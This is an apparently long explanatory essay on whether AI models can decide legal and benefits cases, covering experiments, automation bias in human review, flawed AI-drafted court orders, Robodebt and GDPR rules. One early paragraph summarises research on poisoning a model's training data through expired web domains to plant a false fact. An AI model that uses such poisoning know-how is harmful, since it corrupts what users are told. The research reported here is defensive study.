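Models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another, and courts would have to choose between them. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with five models and 158,388 decisions on an old problem in contract law: whether a company should break a promise to sell goods to one buyer when a second buyer offers enough for the company to compensate the first in full and still come out ahead. In the baseline condition, both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were highly consistent, but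 GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were asked for advice and might rule differently on a breach that had already happened, but a court that adopted either one would probably also be adopting a view of contracts.

How developers build a model also matters. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a panel where one speaker concluded that language models cannot stand in for an ordinary reader, because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. She also worried about a paper by Google researchers, which suggests that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains and putting poisoned images on them. Running the model many times would not expose a planted fact, because each run could repeat it.

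### An examination for Polish adjudicators

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the examination for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, such as a complaint from a builder who believes a town unfairly rejected its bid. This is a much broader task than deciding which of two states' laws applies, which is a small part of a judge's work. Candidates need a legal qualification and at least five years' experience in procurement and civil law.

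The first part of the exam has 50 multiple-choice questions. In the second, candidates have two hours to analyse a set of facts and write a judgment. Human candidates also have an interview about their personal characteristics and professional skills. Karp and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B, a smaller Polish model, both on their own and with a search system that supplied Polish statutes and rulings. They had tuned the search system on five earlier exams.

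The models did well enough on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written part, which the official examining committee marked. Karp and colleagues list invented material, incorrect citations of the law and weak arguments among the problems. They mention a similar result in Brazil's bar exam, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but wrote petitions that specialists found incomplete or incoherent.

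An exam like this measures more of the job than a choice between two answers, and professional examiners set the standard. But one exam is a small sample of judgments. All three models also date from before GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 is one of the two that scored 50% on the car-crash problem. The result is good evidence that a Polish tribunal should not have delegated its judgments to those models in 2025, but it is little evidence about their successors until they take the exam too.

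Karp and colleagues also had models mark the scripts, and those marks often diverged from the committee's. In a newer test, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, alongside three human annotators. The models agreed with the humans 96–98% of the time on whether a given element was present, but their scores for the quality of the reasoning correlated only weakly with the human consensus (between 0.16 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement).

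The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, especially about how comprehensive an answer was, so some of that gap is noise in the human scores. But the models were consistent with one another, which suggests their scores reflect a common standard that differs from the human one. A court that used one model to check another's reasoning could therefore get favorable marks that a lawyer would not have given.

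### Swaying a model with arguments

A good argument must be able to change a fair judge's mind, but she should not side with whoever has the cleverer lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes an experiment designed to find where models fall between ignoring good arguments and yielding to the cleverer lawyer.

One experiment used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, a sign that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. For each case, stronger and weaker models wrote arguments for both sides. Other models then read a five-paragraph summary of the case and a selection of the arguments, and ruled.

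Suppose a model rules for the appellant in 70% of runs when the appellant has the stronger advocate, and in 40% when it has the weaker one. The facts and the law are the same in every run, so the 30-point difference comes from the advocacy. Researchers can measure that difference precisely, but they can't tell whether the model was right to rule differently, because they chose cases without an agreed answer.

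Suttle and Lillis found that having two opposing advocates changes how persuadable a model appears, compared with the usual test in which one party tries to persuade it. Earlier one-sided studies reported that larger models, and models that reason before answering, are harder to persuade. That would be encouraging for courts if it held in two-sided disputes, but it may not. If advocacy matters a great deal, the party who can afford the better drafting model will have an advantage in an AI court. People who can afford better barristers already have an advantage in human courts, so a fair comparison would need human judges and models to rule on the same sets of arguments.

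The order of the evidence should not affect a ruling, but Wills notes that it can influence even judges assessing criminal cases. A court could test a model for the same weakness by giving it the evidence in each case in two different orders, and send the case to a judge whenever the outcome changed.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that changing the format of a question could change a model's interpretation of a legal text, and that the models' interpretations differed from people's. These findings bear directly on Judge Newsom's use of models to interpret "landscaping". In *Deleon* he asked one question ten times, which would not have revealed the effect of format because he did not vary how he asked it.

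*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models showed less of the halo effect than people did, but more of the virtuous victim effect. The halo effect is the tendency to judge a person more favourably in general because of their prestige, and the virtuous victim effect is the tendency to think someone more moral because they have suffered a wrong. If a trial depended on whether to believe the alleged victim, a model with the second tendency might lean towards the prosecution.

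*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave models the profiles of different jurors and showed them emotional statements from defendants. The simulated jurors stuck to their first impressions and were swayed by ideology and by affinity with the defendant. A statement could hurt a defendant as well as help. Such simulations might be useful to a lawyer rehearsing a speech, but they are poor evidence of how a model would rule as itself, because the researchers had asked it to play people with opinions. The simulation also left out deliberation, when jurors might talk each other out of a first impression.

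### What ordinary people find reasonable

Many legal questions are about what is "reasonable", which depends partly on what ordinary people think. An AI's agreement with ordinary people is therefore a better measure of its success on those questions than its agreement with judges is on most other legal questions.

Arbel's 2025 experiments found that models, like people, judge a precaution by how common it is. The models also shared two other human patterns of judgment, one about consent and one about contracts. People think a lie about an important detail, such as a car's mileage, undermines consent less than a lie about what the transaction is, even when they agree that the detail matters more to the person deceived. They also regard hidden fees in contracts as more enforceable than fair. On contracts, the models were closer to ordinary consumers than to elite lawyers.

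In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put simpler questions to many more models. They asked 25 questions of 26 models from six developers and of 500 people recruited online. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many days the government may hold an immigrant before removing them. About half the people gave the quantity they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the one they thought ideal. The researchers asked each model for the reasonable quantity 20 times per question, which produced 13,000 answers in all.

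The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones, but Patel and colleagues describe three differences as needing more research. The models favoured the government and corporations more than people did. Their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and better-educated respondents. The models' answers also varied less than people's, and sometimes a model gave the same number repeatedly, treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

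The lean towards government could matter a great deal in the benefits office, where the state is always one of the parties. Its size is uncertain because the researchers supplied no facts and told the models to give a number without any reasoning. A model deciding a real case would have a file and could think before it answered. The experiment measures a model's first guess about a quantity, which is reasonable to compare with survey answers but differs from a verdict.

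Low variation would change how a jury works. Suppose 30% of the public think a landlord's two hours' notice was reasonable and 70% do not. The chance that a randomly chosen jury of twelve includes at least one person from the minority is

1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 0.99.

If only 2% of a model's answers take the minority view, the chance that at least one of twelve runs does so is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22. The model gets the majority view right in both cases, but in nearly four trials out of five, no simulated juror would argue the landlord's side. Using several models would help less than it seems, because research cited by Patel and colleagues shows that models from different developers also tend to give similar answers.

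### Whether people accept the ruling

Courts depend on losing parties to comply, so it also matters whether people think an AI ruling is fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which members of the public read about cases before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing, and when people could understand its decision.

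The gap arose mainly because participants doubted that the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly. Doubts about whether it would let people speak or treat them with respect mattered less. If this is right, part of the public's objection is a belief about performance, which good test results could change. Philosophical arguments that machines inherently lack a judge's capacities would be harder to answer with data, but they do not seem to be most people's concern.

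In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, even though they recognised that algorithms were cheaper and faster. Their trust in algorithmic judges was especially low in emotionally complex cases. This fits Briggs's guess that taxpayers would let a robot decide about a kettle but not about access to their children.

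Keeping a human in charge may not remove people's distrust of AI. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reviews an experiment with 1,800 participants, in which Fine and colleagues found that people significantly preferred judges who relied on their expertise alone to judges who used AI. The judge made the decision in both conditions. A direct test of human review would have to compare AI rulings that a judge had checked with unchecked ones, and ideally participants would know how thorough the check was.

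In surveys reported by Zhang and Xu, 70% of the public approve of AI in supporting roles, while 2% have high trust in it for key decisions. Trust in the judicial system is not high either, at 35% in the same review.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining a case. They had no money at stake and had not waited a year for a hearing, and the experiments by Chen and Yalcin took place before most people had used a chatbot. Someone who has just lost £900 may care much more about the reasons than a survey participant, or may be relieved that the dispute is over. The American Arbitration Association could test this by asking the losing side in each AI-assisted construction case whether they thought the process was fair, and comparing the answers with those from similar cases that a human arbitrator decided alone.

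## Whether the human who signs remains responsible

Courts that use AI rely on a human signature to keep the decision human. Legal Cheek reports that under Birss's position statement, a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable". This settles who takes the blame for a bad ruling, but it also assumes that the judge who signs has judged the case. Researchers can test whether people who review a machine's work make their own judgment.

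### How a draft steers its reviewer

Few experiments have tested judges checking AI-written rulings, so most of the evidence on automation bias comes from other professions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%.

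Dell'Acqua and colleagues found something similar with a language model in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They gave management consultants a business problem with a spreadsheet and a set of interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong answer, and the consultants needed details from the notes to correct it. About 84% of those who worked without AI got the answer right, compared with 60–70% of those who had GPT-4. The woman with arthritis faces the same danger, because the fact that decides her claim is in her interview. A current model might well find such a detail by itself. But a human check matters only when the model is wrong, and in this experiment the consultants did worse with a mistaken model than without AI.

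A draft can also act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgments towards it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 proposed about eight. The experiment was small, but the participants all knew the roll was irrelevant to the case. A sentence proposed by a model with a good record would presumably influence people more than a dice roll did.

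Dame Victoria Sharp worries more about reasoning than about numbers. According to Rozenberg, she fears that AI will produce "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". For example, a draft on the tenant who contested her eviction on day 15 because she had been in hospital might state the 14-day deadline, note the filing date and conclude that she was too late. A judge could check every sentence and find it correct without asking whether the 14 days should have started later.

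Not every study finds that people defer to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made these participants unusually wary of algorithms. The comparison also doesn't show whether people check human advice properly.

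Some evidence also comes from a real court. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge setting bail saw a risk assessment in randomly selected cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the assessment alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, so the judge was contributing something. But a judge who gets a risk score still has to reach a decision, whereas one who gets a complete draft can simply sign it.

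### One thousand drafts

The value of a reviewer depends on how often the model is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer catches. If a share e of N drafts is wrong and the reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones, the number of wrong decisions that go out is

N × e × (1 − c).

Suppose a benefits office reviews 1,000 drafts, first with an older model and later with a newer one. The figures are invented.

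| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 60% | 20% |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 20 | 8 |

Claimants are better off with the newer model, because 12 fewer of them receive a wrong decision. But the official now corrects 2 drafts instead of 30. Without any review, 10 of the newer model's drafts would go out wrong, still half as many as went out before. The improvement comes from the model, and the official's signature now gives much less assurance that a person has caught the errors in a letter.

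The official probably becomes less watchful. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a legal draft is a different task, but an official who has approved 200 correct letters in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be correct.

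Lord Sales made the same point about courts in November 2026. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, he said that the more reliable AI seems, the greater the danger that people will accept its answers because they are usually right, and that the "human in the loop" may gradually become a rubber stamp. If he is right, better models will not fix weak review and may well make it worse.

Review also becomes harder to justify to whoever pays for it. At ten minutes a draft, 1,000 drafts take about 167 hours. The office gets one correction for every five and a half hours of work with the older model, and one for every 83 hours, or about two working weeks, with the newer one. The table also assumes that the official never wrongly changes a correct draft. With the newer model, an official who did so in three of the 990 correct drafts would add more errors than they corrected.

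An office might still keep the official in case the model suddenly got worse. If a software update raised the share of wrong drafts from 1% to 10%, an official who still caught only 20% of them would let through 80 wrong decisions in every 1,000. She might become more alert once she noticed the errors, but some of the letters would already have gone out.

### Losing the skill to check

Sales also warned in the same speech that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical faculties, which he expects to make reviewers less able to find errors even when they look for them. Courts could then require a human to check every AI judgment while removing the training that teaches people how to check one. Hilborne reports that Sales called this "not a sustainable model". He suggested that some lawyers and judges may need to learn to research and draft without AI, and that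 a smaller "expert cadre" may need more intensive training than lawyers get now.

This is a forecast, and the best evidence for it comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they found one in 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop. Still, the drop appeared within months, among doctors who had built up their skill before the AI arrived. A judge who learned the job by editing AI drafts would not have that earlier skill.

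### Two orders that nobody had checked

A judge's name on an order can prove little about whether the order was properly reviewed, as the cases of two federal judges rebuked by the US Senate Judiciary Committee show. According to the committee, one of them, Henry Wingate, issued an order in July 2025 pausing a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. In a letter about the order's errors, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. An early draft went onto the public record without the usual review. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

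Three weeks before Wingate's order, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had released an opinion in a lawsuit by investors. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the committee, listed the errors defence lawyers had reported. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, quoted passages that did not appear in the rulings it cited, and attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making. Neals (2025) replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which his chambers did not allow, and that this opinion, too, was an early draft released by mistake. Until then, he had given his staff the rule against generative AI only orally.

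If both accounts are right, these cases show that a binding order can go out in a judge's name before anyone has checked it for AI errors, and that a reader can't tell whether anyone has. They don't show that judges miss such errors when they look for them. In both cases the other side's lawyers found the mistakes, in Neals's case after 22 days. A claimant without a lawyer would probably have missed them.

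Both judges have since tightened their procedures. A second clerk now reviews every draft in Wingate's chambers, and his staff attach a printed copy of each case they cite. Neals has put his ban in writing. The printouts should expose invented cases, but they help with invented paragraphs in real judgments only if somebody reads them. Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* reports that D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said a citation to a non-existent report takes 30 seconds to catch, but a real judgment with an invented paragraph will pass any casual check.

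Both judges also took action against the junior who had used AI, and neither mentioned a penalty for himself. But they had to explain publicly what had gone wrong and how they would prevent it, which is part of being answerable.

### Phillips v. Parlade

In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada considered whether a litigant can sue a judge who lets AI decide a case. The litigant, T. Matthew Phillips, was getting divorced in a Nevada family court. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions together as "frivolous" because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He argued that only software would have missed it, so Parlade must have left the whole decision to AI. This was weak evidence, because a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

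American judges are immune from claims for damages even over mistaken or malicious rulings, unless the act was not judicial in nature or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed his case. She held, in an order quoted by Reason, that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute concerned a case before Parlade. The test depends on the kind of act, so it made no difference who or what had done the thinking.

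Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may lawfully hand a decision to it, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out. Other courts may also disagree with her, because a federal trial court's rulings do not bind them.

Eugene Volokh, who publicised the case on Reason's website, noted that a litigant in Phillips's position can still appeal in the state courts. The litigant can also ask a higher court for a writ of mandamus, which orders a judge to do her duty, or file a disciplinary complaint. Chandrachud described an Indian case in which a trial court had relied on four judgments that did not exist, and the Supreme Court called this misconduct rather than error.

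The law therefore treats the ruling as the judge's own, which also protects her from paying damages for it. This immunity exists to make losing parties appeal instead of suing the judge. An appeal court can correct a wrong result without knowing how the judge reached it. But a litigant who wants to show that no human decided the case needs evidence, and Phillips had only a heading in the wrong case.

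Under English law, an official may not let an adviser dictate a decision, so people affected by the decision could also argue that this happened. They would have the same trouble proving it. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) observe in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that many government systems are only partly automated, with a human in the loop, and that much of their use "remains out of sight".

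### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, an American scholar of government technology, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. By assuming that they can, the policies let governments use flawed algorithms and point to the human as a safeguard. The people who chose the system can then shift the blame for its failures onto the staff who operate it.

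Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the official who handles the arthritis claim has to approve 50 letters a day, less than ten minutes for each, and signs the wrongful refusal. She is formally responsible, and she could have opened that one file, but she didn't have time to open all 50. It is unfair to hold her alone responsible for errors that her manager's target made inevitable.

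Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The agency would then submit its evidence to democratic review. This seems right for court drafts too. Green's paper predates ChatGPT, but later results with radiologists and consultants support his argument. Some form of human oversight may still work, so it makes sense to ask what would improve it.

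### What makes a review real

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed human review of automated decisions in draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), extra legal safeguards apply to solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. According to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a decision stays out of that category only if a human reviewer has real authority, understands the basis of the output and can override it. The ICO also wants reviewers to have suitable training, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. They must act before the decision applies to the person, and occasional spot checks are not enough.

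The ICO also spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, Chambers reports. Many described their tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy. The ICO expected to finish the guidance later in 2026, says the law firm Edwin Coe. The ICO does not supervise courts when they act judicially, so courts could use the guidance only as a model.

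Some conditions for meaningful human review are clear without an experiment. An official is reviewing a result only if they have the power to change it, and one who acts after the decision letter has gone out can only repair the damage. Formal authority may still have little effect if a supervisor questions every departure from the model's draft, so an office has to protect people who disagree with the model.

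The evidence for training is weaker than its place in the draft guidance suggests. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of research, much of it on aviation, and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Reviewers do need to understand the system, but an office should not expect a course on automation bias to eliminate the bias.

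The arthritis claim shows that reviewers need the full record, but having it is not enough. It was not enough for the consultants using GPT-4, who had the interview notes, or for the radiologists, who had the images.

Reviewers also need time to use the record. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that giving people more time made them less likely to stick to an AI's wrong answer. The task took seconds, so the study offers little evidence about how long a legal file needs. Reading a forty-page file at two minutes a page takes 80 minutes, so 1,000 files take about 1,333 hours, eight times as long as the ten-minute reviews. Vos said in Sydney that AI will be able to assist judges in far less time than they need to check it.

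There is better evidence for having reviewers form a view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, including making them decide first. These methods reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation of the advice, though people disliked the methods that worked best. Birss's use of ChatGPT in 2023 also fits this approach. He said he already knew the answer to the task he gave it and could recognise an acceptable result.

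In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who decides first may therefore reject more good drafts than bad ones. The method suits routine claims less well than cases where the model is often wrong or the law leaves the judge a real choice.

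There is indirect evidence for requiring reviewers to log their reasons. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a flight simulation made fewer automation bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. An office could ask reviewers to write a sentence on the fact that decided each claim. It should require this whether they accept or reject the draft, or accepting will become the easier choice. A log of what the reviewer opened, and for how long, would also give someone like Phillips better evidence than a heading.

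Reversal rates are easy to record, but a low rate may reflect either a good model or an inattentive reviewer. Planting drafts with known errors would show which, as long as the office removes them before any letter goes out. Airports similarly insert fictional weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) promises "robust testing" of AI tools, and the courts could test judges' review of the output in the same way. If judges caught only two of ten planted errors, the court would know that it had to give them more time or fewer drafts.

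## Decisions on benefits and other entitlements

Benefits agencies have used computers to decide claims for decades, while courts are still debating whether software may write a ruling. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation. Similar agencies decide who qualifies for housing, visas and licences, often without meeting the applicant.

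### Why agencies automate before courts do

Agencies automate partly because they make so many decisions. Sales points out that an official who handles welfare or immigration claims cannot check her reasoning against every past decision, whereas an automated system can apply the same rule each time. Automation also gives claimants faster answers and reduces the number of staff an agency needs, which he calls a powerful incentive when public money is short. He cites a 2024 survey by the UK's National Audit Office in which 70% of government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it, though few had adopted it widely.

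Benefit rules also look mechanical because they are full of ages, dates and income limits, and they usually fix the amount payable. A programmer can turn "under 25 and earning less than £400 a month" into a line of code, but would struggle with a rule that depends on whether a driver took reasonable care.

Agencies also meet less resistance than courts when they introduce a new system. A minister can order officials, but not independent judges, to use it. People who claim benefits rarely have lawyers, and many need the money too urgently to spend a year arguing. A faulty system can therefore run for a long time before someone with the means to challenge it does so, as happened in Australia and the Netherlands.

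### Robodebt in Australia

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits fortnightly, and recipients must report what they earn each fortnight. The tax office holds a separate record of what employers paid each person over the year. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find overpayments by comparing the two records. If they didn't match, the welfare agency asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not produce payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

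Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed nothing. She then lost her job, claimed benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. The system would calculate

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

It would then treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had earned nothing, and the agency would demand most of her benefit back.

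Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could require employers to hand over payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work, and the agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week. Recipients instead had to find the payslips, sometimes several years old. Humans still chose the formula, approved the scheme and hired private debt collectors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

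In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began rejecting debts based on averaging. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, other recipients could not rely on them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay a supposed debt.

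When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers bore these costs, but recipients had already suffered harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

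### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why the model had picked an application. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that the model's use of nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

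Officials and judges did much of the damage without the model. A fraud team treated all customers of certain childminding agencies as suspects and stopped their payments before investigating them individually. The tax authority also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's benefit. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019.

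People outside the tax authority exposed the injustice. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents who used one childminding agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the authority had treated 232 parents in that case unfairly. Two members of parliament and several journalists kept asking for documents. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

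The government resigned in January 2021, although Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The state offered each wronged parent at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 victims, and the cost to taxpayers had reached billions of euros.

### What a generative model would change

Neither scheme used a generative model, but a scheme that did could repeat several of their faults. Both governments made people prove that they did not owe money, often with documents they no longer had. An office could do the same by sending out a model's conclusion and leaving the claimant to disprove it. Sales suggests that if there are signs that a system is making the same mistake repeatedly, English courts could shift the burden to the public authority and have it explain how the system works, because it holds the information.

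A mistake in a shared system also spreads quickly, while appeals correct it one person at a time. Sales notes that English judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, has no formal process for considering all the claims about one algorithm together. He proposes pilot cases and group litigation. Claimants normally have at most three months to start a case, which is very little time to gather evidence about an opaque system, so he wants courts to be more willing to extend the deadline.

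Some of a generative model's faults would be different. A lawyer could show on one sheet of paper why averaging was wrong, and once the government had conceded this, the agency could list every debt that relied on averaging. A generative model might misread one student's payslip and read the next one correctly. Because no single formula would explain the errors, the agency would have to reopen files to find out whom it had wronged. Sales also doubts that courts would order an agency to redo every past decision if this would cause chaos.

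However, a current model could probably detect from the student's payslips that her job ended halfway through the year. The Australian agency stopped collecting such evidence because it took staff too long, and a model could read it quickly. Generative models could therefore have helped to prevent Robodebt, if the agency had wanted to know what people earned in each fortnight. The Dutch case is less encouraging, because removing nationality from the file would not guarantee equal treatment. A model could still respond to a claimant's name or writing style.

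### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way (Article 22(1)). The solely automated refusal of an allowance qualifies. Article 22(2) makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

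Benefits agencies usually rely on the second exception, which covers decisions authorised by law. A government that wants to refuse claims automatically can ask parliament for a law that allows it. Under Article 22(3), organisations that rely on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the GDPR requires "suitable measures" to protect people but leaves the details to that law, so Article 22 limits welfare ministries less than its first paragraph suggests.

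In *SCHUFA* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one organisation produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender would have a duty to disclose information that only SCHUFA held, and SCHUFA would have no duty to disclose it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person has not objected.

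The same reasoning could apply to benefits decisions. If officials almost always refuse a claim when a model recommends refusal, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision, even if an official signs the letter. However, the ruling concerned a loan, and the court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. A score that only selects files for a proper investigation, as the Dutch one was supposed to, would be harder to challenge.

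### Britain's looser rules and an American requirement

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the government found the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation. Article 22A defines the decisions covered, 22B limits the use of sensitive data, 22C lists the safeguards and 22D lets ministers make further rules.

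| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Solely automated decisions with significant effects are prohibited, with exceptions | They are allowed, with safeguards |
| Grounds | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Most lawful grounds for using personal data, but not the new "recognised legitimate interests" |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contract or a law that requires or permits the decision |
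| Safeguards | Human intervention and a right to comment and contest; an authorising law sets its own | Notice, a right to comment and contest, and human intervention, in every case |
| Power to adjust | EU legislation | Ministers can specify which decisions are significant and change the safeguards by regulation |

A disability claim contains health data, so the tighter limits in Article 22B apply to it. A claim for unemployment benefit may contain none, and a British agency could then refuse it automatically if it offered the safeguards. But the presence of health data is a poor guide to harm, since a person wrongly refused either benefit can lose her home. The UK's safeguards also help mainly after the decision, when the claimant has to ask for human intervention.

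Summers, in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, argues that the change weakens an existing protection, but he would not simply restore the old article. He thinks human involvement should depend on how much empathy, judgment or discretion a decision requires. This approach suits benefits decisions better than a single rule would, though someone still has to work out which decisions require judgment.

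Section 221(h) of the Social Security Act requires the US Social Security Administration to make every reasonable effort to have a qualified physician, psychiatrist or psychologist complete the medical part of the review before it makes a first decision on a disability claim. Congress extended this rule in 2015 to end an experiment in which some examiners decided claims without a doctor. The rule is easier to check than a general right to human involvement because it specifies a qualified professional and a stage of the claim, but it does not guarantee that the doctor reads the file carefully.

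### The EU's attempt to loosen Article 22

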